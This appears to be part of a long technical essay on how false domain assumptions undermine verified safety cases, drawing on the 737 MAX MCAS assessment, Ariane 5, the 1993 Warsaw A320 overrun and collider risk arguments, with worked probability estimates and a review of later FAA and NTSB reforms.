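The pilots also made mistakes. The first officer did not carry out the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed when the captain asked him to, and he took about four minutes to find the checklist, although it is listed on the handbook's cover. His training records already described problems with checklists and aircraft handling, which Lion Air's extra briefings had not fixed. The captain's records noted a need to improve teamwork. Neither pilot declared an emergency, and a controller kept giving them new headings, eight in all.

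The criticism of the checklist work is fair, but a faster first officer might not have helped much. One step required the crew to compare the airspeed indicators while the airplane was in trim and stable, and MCAS prevented that. The indicators also differed by only about 15 knots, while the checklist treated airspeed as unreliable when the difference was more than 20. The checklist the crew had chosen fitted the first alarms but did not deal with the trim.

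A similar dispute arose over Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. After Ethiopia published its final report in December 2022, the NTSB and its French counterpart, the BEA, commented that the report had not given enough attention to the crew's performance. The NTSB accepted that MCAS was part of the cause, but argued that the crew could have recovered by following the existing procedures. The BEA also criticised the crew's actions before MCAS first activated.

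### Whether crew errors rescue the assumption

The maintenance findings do little to support Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond to an unintended activation within four seconds. They help explain why the Lion Air sensor gave a false reading, which a better installation test would have prevented. The hazard assessment dealt with how pilots would respond after an activation had already happened.

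The findings about the crews support the claim that pilots could recover. One crew did, and the captain of flight 610 kept control through more than 20 MCAS activations, so MCAS did not make the airplane impossible to fly from the start. But to justify a "major" rating, Boeing needed to show that pilots would recover, and how reliably.

The FAA's limits of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for major conditions and 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic ones give an idea of the reliability required. If unintended activation occurred at the limit for a major condition and became catastrophic whenever the pilots failed to control it, they could fail no more than

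10⁻⁹ ÷ 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁴

or once in 10,000 activations. (The FAA does not ask manufacturers to do this calculation.) Two of the three crews in the recorded cases lost control. Investigators looked closely at flight 043 only because the next flight crashed, so these cases are not a fair sample, and other crews may have dealt with an activation without anyone hearing of it. But to bring two failures down to one in 10,000, there would have to have been about 20,000 activations.

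At that level of reliability, the weaknesses of individual pilots don't excuse a wrong assumption. The assumption had to hold even for a first officer who struggles with checklists and a captain who explains too little, because airlines employ such pilots and regulators license them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that US airline pilots generally need 1,500 hours of experience, while some other countries let co-pilots start with only a commercial licence. It also found that neither Boeing's test pilots nor the FAA pilots who evaluated training were representative of the pilots who would fly the MAX.

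Better training could have made the assumption more accurate, and in that sense the airlines share responsibility. But neither the manuals nor the training mentioned MCAS, and the AOA DISAGREE alert did not work on the Lion Air airplane. The NTSB points out that the FAA lets manufacturers assume a correct pilot response only if, among other conditions, they design controls and warnings to minimise crew errors. Boeing had not examined the combination of alarms that a false sensor reading would produce, so it had not shown that the MAX met this condition for MCAS.

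## How much safety a verified chain can establish

A system safety assessment (SSA) supports claims such as "this failure will occur less than once in ten million flight hours". Such a figure holds only if the analysis behind it is right, and Boeing's analysis of MCAS contained a false assumption about pilots. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains how the chance of such an error changes the final figure, using the safety of particle colliders as its main test case.

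### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Let X be the harm, A the statement that the analysis is sound, and ¬A the statement that it is flawed. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

The chance of harm is the chance of harm if the analysis is right, multiplied by the chance that the analysis is right, plus the chance of harm if the analysis is wrong, multiplied by the chance that the analysis is wrong. A safety analysis supplies only P(X | A), the chance of harm if the analysis is right. Ord and colleagues point out that no argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is flawed, since that would take a further argument.

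For a traced chain, A means that the domain assumptions are true, the requirements follow from them, and the tests are genuine. Verification gives engineers better grounds for their estimate of P(X | A). If their doubt concerns a domain assumption, P(¬A) stays the same until somebody validates that assumption.

Suppose engineers calculate a 1 in 10 million chance of an accident per flight hour, but there is a 1 per cent chance that one of their assumptions is false. The overall risk then depends on how dangerous the system is if that assumption is false.

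| Chance of harm per hour if the assumption is false | Combined chance per hour | Compared with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | About a tenth higher |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | About double |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | About 11 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | About 100 times |

The last row comes from

0.99 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

and the 1 per cent doubt contributes about 99 per cent of it. If engineers made the verified part a hundred times more reliable, the total would hardly change. To bring it down to twice the claimed figure, they would have to reduce the doubt from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000.

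The combined figure describes what somebody knows. It does not predict how often the failure will occur, because a false assumption is false on every flight. In a fleet that flies ten million hours a year, the harm in the last row would occur about once a year if the assumption were true and 10,000 times a year if it were false. Neither case would produce the average of about a hundred. The manufacturer would soon find out which case it was in, but perhaps only through accidents.

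A doubtful analysis could also have overstated the risk. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary probabilities. But when the claimed probability is close to zero, almost any other value is higher.

P(¬A) is harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues start from the retraction rate of biomedical papers. By one estimate, that rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. This is a weak guide to engineering, where a regulator reviews the work and the errors differ in kind.

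Their example from physics is closer. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American accelerator, put the yearly chance of producing a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion. It took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.9999³⁰ ≈ 0.003

which is more than a million times the claimed risk. The collider had run for five years when two researchers found a real flaw. The safety case relied on the Earth's long survival, but nobody could have observed a planet on which the disaster had already happened. Their corrected estimate was below 1 in a trillion a year, so this flaw had not hidden a danger. P(X | ¬A) can be small too, and a critic who finds an error still has to ask how much it matters.

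Some claimed probabilities of disaster are so small that the second product, the chance of a flaw times the chance of disaster given a flaw, must dominate. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, a 2017 legal paper, reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who worked on the safety of a later collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if both chances in the second product were one in a billion, it would be 10⁻¹⁸, which is far larger. The paper draws on Ord and colleagues to argue that figures as low as Mangano's are not robust.

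Ord and colleagues mention Ariane 5 among errors of calculation, as a case of leftover code. It fits better with what they call model failure, in which people understand the general theory but leave something out when they apply it. Their main example is the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, whose designers understood the physics but neglected the contribution of lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Ariane 5's engineers likewise understood how a rocket's motion affects its sensors, but nobody used the new trajectory to work out the range of BH.

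A second analysis can reduce the doubt if it does not share the first one's weaknesses. Two independent analyses, each with a 1 per cent chance of error, would both be wrong only once in 10,000 cases. But independence is hard to achieve. When researchers had several programs written from the same specification, the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. The four checks on Ariane 5 had a similar problem, because all of them left out the trajectory or relied on work that left it out.

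### A factor of a thousand in the MCAS assessment

The limit for unintended MCAS activation in the wider operational envelope, where Boeing rated it "hazardous", was about once in ten million flight hours. The Joint Authorities Technical Review observed that the SSA reached this figure by multiplying the probability of a system failure by a 1-in-1,000 chance that the airplane is in that envelope:

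P(system failure) × 10⁻³ ≤ 10⁻⁷

The system could therefore fail as often as once in 10,000 hours and still meet the requirement. The "major" rating for normal flight already set a stricter limit of once in 100,000 hours, so on these numbers the hazardous rating added no further constraint. This helps explain how Boeing could rate the failure hazardous in one part of the flight envelope and still let MCAS rely on one sensor at a time.

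The factor of 1 in 1,000 came from AC 25-7C, the FAA's guide to flight tests. The panel thought the factor was meant to help select the conditions in which test pilots evaluate an airplane's handling. Manufacturers do not normally use it to show that a system is reliable enough.

The multiplication is correct only if the failure is hazardous in that envelope alone and does not make the airplane more likely to enter it. Both conditions were doubtful, because MCAS activated in ordinary flight on all three flights with recorder data, and by pushing the nose down it could take the airplane out of the normal envelope. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the severity rating should have accounted for how failures and flight envelopes affect each other.

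Suppose there were a 1 per cent chance that the failure was just as serious in ordinary flight. (The percentage is again illustrative.) The factor would then become

0.99 × 10⁻³ + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.011

or about 1 in 91 instead of 1 in 1,000. The combined chance would be 11 times the calculated one, however reliable the sensor and computer were.

### What the FAA expected after the first crash

On 3 December 2018, five weeks after the Lion Air accident, the FAA estimated how many more MAX airplanes would crash if Boeing did not fix MCAS. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the estimate was more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the fleet's life. It assumed a future fleet of 4,800 airplanes, a fleet life of 30 years, and pilots who had received the FAA's emergency directive.

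The Columbian article *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* gives the exact figure as 15.4 crashes. The FAA must issue at least an airworthiness directive when the figure exceeds 0.02, and 15.4 is 770 times that threshold. The FAA had already issued its directive, and it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing changed the software, which the FAA expected to be ready by July 2019.

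The estimate assumed that only 1 pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly to an unintended activation. If the number of crashes is proportional to that share, the FAA was expecting about 1,540 activations. Suppose each airplane flies 3,000 hours a year. The fleet would then fly 432 million hours in its lifetime, with these rates:

- activations: 1,540 ÷ 432 million ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour
- crashes: 15.4 ÷ 432 million ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

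The first rate is within the 10⁻⁵ limit for a major condition, but the second is 36 times the limit for a catastrophic one. Under the FAA's assumptions, the equipment could therefore meet its numerical requirement for 30 years while the fleet lost an airplane every two years.

Over the few months until July the danger looked much smaller. By March 2019 the fleet had grown to 387 airplanes. If the risk is spread evenly over airplanes and months, the expected number of crashes in the seven months after the estimate was about

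15.4 × (387 ÷ 4,800) × (7 ÷ 360) ≈ 0.024

or roughly a 1 in 40 chance of one more accident. That may be why waiting seemed tolerable to the FAA, but the figure depends heavily on the pilots.

| Share of pilots who fail to respond properly | Crashes over the fleet's life | Expected crashes by July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 15.4 | 0.024 |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 0.24 |
| 2 in 3 (the three recorded flights) | about 1,030 | about 1.6 |

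The last row uses a small and unrepresentative sample, and its lifetime figure is unrealistic because the FAA would have grounded the fleet long before then. The middle row still gives about a 1 in 5 chance of another crash before July, and the Ethiopian Airlines airplane crashed on 10 March. The staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure thought the assumption greatly overestimated how well pilots would respond, since one of Boeing's own test pilots had responded too slowly in a simulator.

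The Columbian quotes Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, on where such numbers come from. For a different analysis, he asked several FAA pilots how likely a crew was to respond wrongly to a particular failure. Their answers varied enormously, and he settled on 1 in 100 as a reasonable average. He said the method "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative".

Congress later ordered an independent evaluation of the method, but the FAA declined to discuss the MAX estimate with the expert panel that carried it out. In the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), the panel found that the FAA's decision guidance considered only single best estimates. Analysts sometimes varied one input at a time but did not calculate how uncertainties in several inputs might combine. The panel also found no documented process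 for independent review of the results.

Two weeks after the estimate, Boeing reviewed its certification work for the FAA. Its engineers had identified the possibility of false data from one angle-of-attack sensor but left it out of their assessment of single and multiple failures "per Engineering judgment". They had finished that assessment before Boeing redesigned MCAS and did not repeat it afterward. They had also calculated that losing one sensor and then getting a false reading from the other was extremely improbable, so they accepted that combination without testing it in a simulator.

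Boeing concluded that none of this broke the rules, and an FAA examination in early 2019 also found no noncompliance. Even if both were right, following the process did not establish how the next crew would respond. The third omission also shows how accepting that a failure is extremely improbable can discourage engineers from finding out what it would do.

### A landing in Warsaw and errors in two spacecraft

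The Lufthansa accident of 1993, Easterbrook's example of a false domain assumption, involved more complicated logic than the wheel pulses in his simplified version. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives a separate condition for each braking system:

- Reverse thrust required the shock absorbers on both main landing gears to be compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each.
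- The ground spoilers, panels that reduce the wing's lift, required either the same compression or wheel speeds above 72 knots on both sides.
- The wheel brakes required both sets of wheels to be turning at a certain speed.

The crew had received a warning of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, and followed the flight manual by flying a faster approach. The airplane descended the last 50 feet about 20 knots above the recommended speed for its weight, with a tailwind. Its right landing gear touched the runway lightly 770 metres from the start. The left gear touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reverse thrust began to work only then, and the wheel brakes about four seconds after that.

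The runway was 2,800 metres long and covered with water. The airplane ran off the end at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on.

By a rough estimate, the airplane might just have stopped on the runway without the delay. After the left gear touched down, it slowed from 154 to 72 knots in the remaining 1,275 metres, an average deceleration of about 1.9 m/s². At that rate, it would have needed about 2,000 metres to stop from its first touchdown at about 170 knots, and it had 2,030. The speed, the tailwind and the water left so little margin that a nine-second delay could be decisive.

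The software followed its specification here too, but the specification relied on the false assumption that an airplane on the runway presses firmly on both landing gears. The software's rule and the manual's rule to add speed against wind shear were each sensible for the hazard they addressed. However, the extra speed made the assumption less likely to hold, because a faster wing produces more lift and leaves less weight on the wheels.

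Three accidents chosen because they fit a pattern cannot show how common the pattern is. Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical, embedded systems*, instead studied software errors that engineers had found during integration and system testing of two spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. Of these, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo were safety-related, meaning that their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. These safety-related errors arose most commonly from requirements.

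That supports the claim that requirements are a frequent source of dangerous errors, although not every wrong requirement comes from a false assumption about the world. A later summary with the same title, *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), adds that this development process could be called effective because it caught the problems before deployment. The two spacecraft therefore show that testing whole systems can expose errors in requirements, as a full test of Ariane 5's guidance units would have done.

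However, testing does not find everything. *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) reports that engineers continue to discover requirements for complicated systems, such as spacecraft, after deployment.

### Whether anyone could have known

Investigators who know how an accident happened can nearly always find an assumption that was false. Every engineering project relies on many assumptions, and most of them cause no trouble. It is fair to blame engineers for a false assumption only if people could have checked it with information available when they made or renewed the decision.

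| False assumption | What people could have checked it against |
|---|---|
| BH stays within 16 bits (Ariane 5) | The planned trajectory, which the simulation team already used |
| Exceptions come from random hardware faults (Ariane 5) | The code analysis, which found seven variables that could cause an exception |
| Pilots respond within about four seconds (737 MAX) | Boeing's own simulator tests and published studies of pilots |
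| Unintended activation is hazardous only in the wider envelope (737 MAX) | A simulator test with the stick shaker and conflicting instruments |
| An airplane on the runway loads both landing gears (Warsaw) | Calculated loads for a fast, light landing, set against the 6,300 kg threshold |

In a simulator session for the 737 MAX, a Boeing test pilot took ten seconds to respond to a runaway stabilizer. Boeing recorded this result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that the company had told the FAA. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, said he learned of the result only while preparing for an interview with the committee's staff in May 2020. He added that he had always known a runaway stabilizer would be catastrophic if pilots did not intervene. That is true, but the simulator result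 concerned whether they would intervene in time.

The Warsaw case is less clear. Engineers could have done the calculation, and may have done it and accepted the result. A lower threshold would have made braking more dependable after a light landing, but it might also have made it easier for reverse thrust to deploy in the air, which is a worse hazard. The assumption may therefore have been the best available choice, even though it could sometimes fail.

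The flaw in the collider analysis gives the objection more support. The flaw came from a missing idea about how to interpret the Earth's survival rather than from missing data, and no one can schedule a check for an idea before someone has thought of it.

For many other accidents, the available evidence doesn't show whether anyone had a reasonable chance to find the fault. Leveson, an MIT engineer who studied spacecraft accidents, found that several accident reports blamed the software without investigating its development.

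A more difficult version of the objection is that each assumption may be easy to check on its own, but nobody can check them all with equal care. With 100 assumptions, each 99.9 per cent likely to be true, and independent of one another, the chance that at least one is false is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.10

Engineers therefore have to choose which assumptions to examine, and the second product in the formula suggests starting with those that are both doubtful and dangerous if false. In the two main cases, this would have left a short list. Ariane 5's engineers had three unprotected variables to examine, and Boeing had made pilot action its main protection against unintended activation.

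Criticism of the FAA's December 2018 decision also does not depend on hindsight. Three months before the second crash, the FAA already knew of one accident and its suspected cause, and had an estimate that depended directly on how pilots would respond.

### What aviation's safety record supports

The safety record of airliners suggests that verified chains can give more than weak evidence of safety. In his covering letter to the FAA, the chairman of the Joint Authorities Technical Review gives a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. US airlines had one passenger death in more than ten years. He says the FAA's certification process played a major part in this record.

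This is good evidence that false assumptions rarely cause disasters in aviation, but it does not show how much the chain of requirements and tests contributes to that safety. Airliners also have design margins and trained crews, and investigators study accidents so that engineers can correct false assumptions. Decades of service also test many of the assumptions made in an airplane's design.

A new aircraft type has not yet built up a long safety record, and a worldwide average can conceal its crash rate. At the average rate, two fatal crashes would be expected in 5 to 6 million flights. The MAX fleet numbered 387 when the second airplane crashed, 22 months after the type entered service. Even if Boeing had delivered all 387 on the first day, each would have had to make about 20 flights a day to reach that total. The MAX's crash rate was therefore far above the average for airliners.

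Nor can a short period without accidents confirm the very low probabilities in a safety assessment. If a failure occurs once in ten million hours on average, the chance of seeing none in T hours is

e^(−T ÷ 10,000,000)

which falls to 5 per cent only after about 30 million hours. A fleet flying ten million hours a year would need three years without a single event to support a claim of 10⁻⁷ at that level of confidence, and 300 years to support a claim of 10⁻⁹.

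Ord and colleagues recommend testing a risk estimate against the smaller, more common mishaps it also predicts, which provide information sooner. For the MAX, such a test could have compared the assumed frequency of false stall warnings with airline records, and the assumed four-second response time with how quickly ordinary crews responded to those warnings.

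## Changes made to check assumptions as well as requirements

After the Ariane 5 and 737 MAX accidents, engineers repaired the failed designs, and investigators and regulators then looked for ways to catch false assumptions earlier. The repairs were concrete and fairly quick, but the changes in procedure took years, and there is much less evidence that those changes work.

### Repairs that made the assumption matter less

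ESA repaired Ariane 5 by switching off the alignment function after lift-off and keeping the guidance processors running after a fault. The rocket then no longer depended on BH staying within 16 bits, or on exceptions coming only from random hardware faults, so nobody had to prove either assumption.

The repairs fixed only the problems that Flight 501 had exposed. On the next flight, in October 1997, the guidance units worked, but the main engine made the rocket roll more than engineers had expected. The engine shut down early and left the payloads in a lower orbit than planned.

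In November 2020 the FAA approved a redesigned MCAS and allowed US airlines to fly the 737 MAX again. Boeing had made three main changes:

- MCAS uses both angle-of-attack sensors, and stays off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than a set amount.
- It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high.
- It cannot move the stabilizer further than pilots can counter by pulling on the column.

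The sensors on Lion Air flight 610 differed by about 21 degrees, so the new software would have switched MCAS off. If both sensors are wrong in the same way, the other two changes still limit the movement. A crew that never touches the trim switches should be able to hold the nose up, so safety depends much less on the assumption that pilots re-trim within four seconds.

Using two sensors introduces an assumption of its own, that they rarely fail together. Suppose each gives a false high reading once in 100,000 hours. If the faults are independent, the chance of both in the same hour is

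10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

But if one fault in a hundred affects both sensors alike, perhaps because the same workshop miscalibrated them, the chance is about 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher.

A single false reading can still set off the stick shaker and corrupt the airspeed display. Congress has since required further "safety enhancements" for the MAX: a calculated angle of attack to serve as a third source, and a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning. The deadlines, set out in the U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements* and the section after it, run from the date the FAA certifies the largest model, the 737-10. Starting one year after that date, the FAA may not issue a first airworthiness certificate to any MAX that lacks the enhancements. After three years, no MAX may fly without them.

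### Assumption records

Engineers can treat an assumption like a requirement, with its own entry in the project's database. An entry for Boeing's assumption about pilots might have looked like this.

| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Pilots re-trim within about four seconds of an unintended MCAS activation |
| Owner | A named human factors engineer |
| Evidence | FAA flight-test guidance; simulator sessions without alarms; one test pilot who took ten seconds |
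| What depends on it | The "major" rating, and therefore the use of one sensor at a time |
| Reopen if | MCAS's authority, its speed range or the accompanying alarms change |

The Ariane 5 inquiry board recommended several parts of such a record, including better upkeep of justification documents (R12) and trajectory data in specifications (R10). In its current guidance on safety assessments, the FAA asks manufacturers to justify their assumptions as an integral part of the analysis and to summarise the justification there. Boeing kept its assumptions about pilots in coordination sheets that the FAA did not receive, and such a summary would have shown them to the regulator. However, in its guidance on assumptions, the FAA does not ask manufacturers to name an owner for each assumption or to list the conclusions that would fail if it were false.

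In 2014, three years before the 737 MAX entered service, the NTSB recommended that the FAA give its certification engineers written guidance and training to ensure that manufacturers identify and justify the assumptions in their safety assessments of new technology (recommendation A-14-119). The FAA issued the guidance in August 2024, together with *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a new rule for large airplanes.

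A complete record can still contain a false assumption. Boeing could have filled in the evidence field by citing FAA guidance on response times, and a reviewer who checked only for empty fields would have accepted it. The ten-second result would have helped only if someone had entered it and someone else had asked what it meant.

Records also cannot include assumptions that nobody has noticed. A method from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA, 2024) for predicting pilot errors may help find them. Engineers define their assumptions, analyse the crew's tasks and look for possible errors. Working through each task may reveal an assumption missing from the original list. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method based on control, has a similar use because analysts ask when a command would be unsafe even if every component worked.

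### Design changes that reopen the hazard analysis

Linking an assumption to a design is most useful when the design changes. If Boeing had linked its pilot-response assumption to MCAS's authority, increasing that authority from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees would have flagged the assumption for review.

The FAA now advises manufacturers to update the functional hazard assessment (FHA) as needed while a design develops. If they modify an already certified airplane, they should at least assess how the change affects its system safety assessment (SSA). The FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*, which covers the reforms that followed the crashes, also describes a new policy on classifying design changes. Manufacturers must evaluate a change as "major" if it would appreciably affect a characteristic that bears on the airplane's airworthiness. In 2023 the FAA published draft policies on notifying the agency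 of changes that materially alter safety-critical information already submitted.

These policies address the outdated SSA for the MAX's stabilizer, which still gave the old limit of 0.6 degrees. They do less to address the reasoning behind the unchanged rating, because Boeing reassessed MCAS but relied on the same assumption about pilots. Under the current guidance, the assessment of a modification may end in "a simple statement" that the existing SSA applies. That is reasonable for a new reading light, but for a flight control it could repeat what happened in 2016 unless someone has to explain why each old assumption still holds.

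A review triggered only by changes to the system would also have missed Ariane 5's problem. The guidance software stayed the same while the rocket's trajectory changed, so changes in the system's surroundings have to trigger a review too. Under an FAA provision of this kind, manufacturers who rely on the good record of a similar system should identify the differences between the two systems and explain why the older one's service history applies. For BH, an engineer would have had to list the new trajectory as a difference.

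### Tests that start from the cause

Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabilizer directly and left out the alarms. A test that starts from the cause would simulate a false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor and let the simulator produce all the resulting effects, including the alarms.

In a letter to the FAA six months after the second 737 MAX crash, the NTSB (2019) asked for the manufacturer to consider "all possible flight deck alerts and indications" wherever a safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond at once to an uncommanded flight control input. The FAA now lists sensors that feed several systems among the possible sources of common-cause failures. It also notes that conditions rated minor or major on their own may be hazardous or catastrophic in combination. Both points apply to the MAX, for which Boeing assessed the false air data and the unintended trim separately.

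Starting from the cause also keeps the work manageable. If an airplane has 200 listed failure conditions, engineers who wanted to test every pair would need

200 × 199 ÷ 2 = 19,900

tests, and most pairs would have no reason to occur together. If 50 sensors can each read too high or too low, 100 tests would cover the combinations that a single false reading produces.

Industry guidelines have moved toward checking assumptions as well as requirements. In December 2023 the engineering society SAE International published ARP4754B, which covers developing aircraft and their systems, and ARP4761A, which covers assessing their safety. ARP4761A added cascading effects analysis, in which engineers follow one failure through the other systems it affects. The FAA recognises the ARP methods as acceptable when engineers apply them correctly.

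The realism of such a test depends on the simulator and the people in it. Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the forces on the manual trim wheel, so even a test with every alarm sounding would have made the wheel seem easier to turn than it was. Pilots who know a failure is coming also respond sooner than pilots on an ordinary flight. The engineers choose which causes to inject, and they might test a sensor that sticks or reads 20 degrees too high but not one that drifts slowly, which could confuse a crew for longer.

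On Ariane 5, the equivalent test was the missing run on the planned trajectory, which needed no injected fault.

### What the 2024 rule would have changed

The FAA's rule on safety assessments took effect on 26 September 2024. Its main purpose is to limit latent failures, which nobody detects when they occur. For example, a lock might break without any warning, so that the airplane is one further failure away from an accident until someone inspects it. If a catastrophe would take only two failures, and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, manufacturers now have to limit both the chance of the hidden failure and the risk that remains once it has occurred. The FAA gives an example in which the hidden failure is present on one flight in a thousand and the second failure occurs once in a million hours:

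10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

These limits would not have affected the original MCAS. One false reading was enough to activate it, and its effects were obvious straight away.

Another provision, that no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, seems more relevant to the MAX. According to the FAA, regulators had inadvertently removed this requirement from the general rule in 1970, although manufacturers continued to follow it in practice. MCAS relied on one sensor, so the requirement would have ruled out the design if Boeing had rated unintended activation "catastrophic". The requirement does not apply to a "major" condition. Whether it applies therefore still depends on the severity rating, which can still depend on an assumption about pilots.

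The guidance published with the rule goes further. If a rating relies on pilots acting, the FAA wants the manufacturer to consider what happens if they respond late or not at all. If the result would be severe, the failure may count as an "unsafe system operating condition", and the airplane must then give the crew suitable information in time. The FAA also says manufacturers should not use pilot action as a substitute for sound system design. Boeing's ten-second simulator result would have been hard to leave out of such an assessment. But the guidance is voluntary, and it could lead to a better warning without a higher rating.

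The guidance is also relevant to the factor of 1 in 1,000 in Boeing's assessment. Engineers who multiply the probability of a failure by the probability of a flight condition should make sure that the two are independent or account for the connection between them. Boeing's calculation did not include that connection.

The rule applies to new designs and significant changes, so it does not require manufacturers to reassess airplanes already in service. The FAA expects it to cost manufacturers very little, because most or all of its provisions were already in effect through industry practice, special conditions or equivalent findings. Manufacturers also had to meet very similar European rules. This overlap makes the rule easier to adopt, but it suggests that the rule alone will change little about how companies assess safety.

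### The seven NTSB recommendations

The NTSB's letter of September 2019 contained seven recommendations about pilots and alerts.

| Number | What the NTSB asked the FAA to do |
|---|---|
| A-19-10 | Make Boeing reconsider its 737 MAX assessments with all possible alerts, and improve the design, procedures or training where needed |
| A-19-11 | Require the same for all other US-certified transport airplanes |
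| A-19-12 | Tell foreign regulators about A-19-11 and encourage them to consider it |
| A-19-13 | Develop robust methods for validating assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures |
| A-19-14 | Build those methods into the regulations and re-examine the assumptions that FAA guidance permits |
| A-19-15 | Develop design standards for tools that show pilots which failure matters most |
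| A-19-16 | Require such tools on transport airplanes |

The FAA (2021) said it was fully committed to addressing all the expert recommendations about the MAX. Its later publications leave the status of these seven NTSB recommendations unclear as of 2026. The FAA names four NTSB recommendations that the 2024 rule addresses, none of which is among the seven. Its November 2024 summary of its reforms does not give the status of each of the seven.

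Some of these recommendations have been partly carried out. The redesigned MCAS and new pilot training relate to A-19-10. For A-19-15 and A-19-16, Congress has barred the FAA from certifying a new transport airplane unless its alerting system separates warnings, cautions and advisories and helps the crew decide what to do first. The ban began on 27 December 2022 but exempts applications submitted before 27 December 2020. A-19-11 has the widest scope because other airplanes in service may rely on similar assumptions. The 2024 rule does not reopen those airplanes' assessments.

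The two recommendations about validation, A-19-13 and A-19-14, matter most for the false assumption in the MAX assessment. Congress addressed this subject in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Under the U.S. Code, a manufacturer will have to show that its assumptions about how long pilots take to respond are realistic. The assumptions must be based on test data, analysis or another technical method, and reflect the scientific consensus among human factors experts. Citing only the traditional four-second assumption would not meet this standard. The requirement takes effect only after the FAA issues regulations under a separate section of the Act.

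Regulators and manufacturers have done substantial preparatory work. According to the Department of Transportation, the FAA has completed a preliminary review of its human factors rules and pilot-response assumptions to decide what to change. Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz, at the department's Volpe research centre, wrote a paper for the FAA on bringing human factors into its regulatory work. A working group of the manufacturers' association GAMA reviewed the recommendations made after the crashes and lists crew assumptions, response time and representative pilots among its main topics (GAMA, 2023).

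The FAA's current guidance still relies heavily on judgement. Under it, manufacturers should verify that pilots will recognise a warning and can be expected to act in time, by consulting pilots and human factors specialists and, in complex cases, by running tests. The FAA does not specify a response time in seconds or a standard experiment. It also does not assign a probability to crew errors, so there is no agreed level of evidence for validating an assumption about pilots.

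### Reviewers who examine the argument

Ariane 5's inquiry board wanted reviewers to consider the substance of arguments (R9). The nearest equivalent in US certification is the Technical Advisory Board, a group of specialists independent of the project under review. The FAA formed one for the MAX's recertification, has another for the Boeing 777X, and in February 2022 extended their use to more kinds of project. The FAA says members may look for features whose failure could be catastrophic, ask whether similar systems have caused problems on other aircraft, and carry out secondary design reviews.

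A board that looked at MCAS in 2016 could have asked why the system had kept its rating when it could move the stabilizer four times as far as before. But a board may also be asked to determine whether FAA specialists reviewed all the major issues, and it could do that just by counting reviews. Experts from outside the project may also share its assumptions. In 2016, many would have accepted the four-second response time because it came from the FAA.

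Since late 2021, the FAA groups that evaluate training needs for new transport airplanes have also had to include airline pilots with different levels of experience. This addresses a known weakness, because the MAX's evaluators were not representative of the pilots who would fly it. The change affects training requirements directly, but it affects a hazard rating only if someone passes the results on to the engineers.

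Other changes concern people who withhold information or are pressured to do so. Companies whose employees make findings for the FAA must now investigate and report any interference with that work, and those employees may speak freely to FAA officials. This could help when an engineer doubts an assumption that their manager wants to keep, but not when everyone believes the assumption.

### Watching for signs in service

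Once an airplane is flying, airlines learn things its designers could only assume. An advisory committee on certification therefore recommended that manufacturers share the assumptions and conclusions of their safety assessments with operators, and use the operators' feedback to validate them. In its reply, the FAA (2022) committed to evaluating its regulations, policies and standards on how people and machines interact.

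If Boeing had told airlines that it expected pilots to re-trim within four seconds, the airlines could have checked this against their own crews' performance in training. The crew of Lion Air flight 043 took longer than that on the evening before the first crash. For a monitoring system to have helped before the crash, a report of their experience would have had to reach Boeing within hours, and the captain's maintenance entry left out the most important facts.

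Success rates alone are slow to reveal a problem. If crews fail to respond properly in a share p of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Even if crews had responded perfectly in all 27 stick-shaker events in Boeing's records, the true failure rate could still have been as high as about 1 in 10, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that it was below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 events without a failure. Response times are far more informative, because a few crews taking ten seconds to respond would cast doubt on a four-second assumption, even if they recovered.

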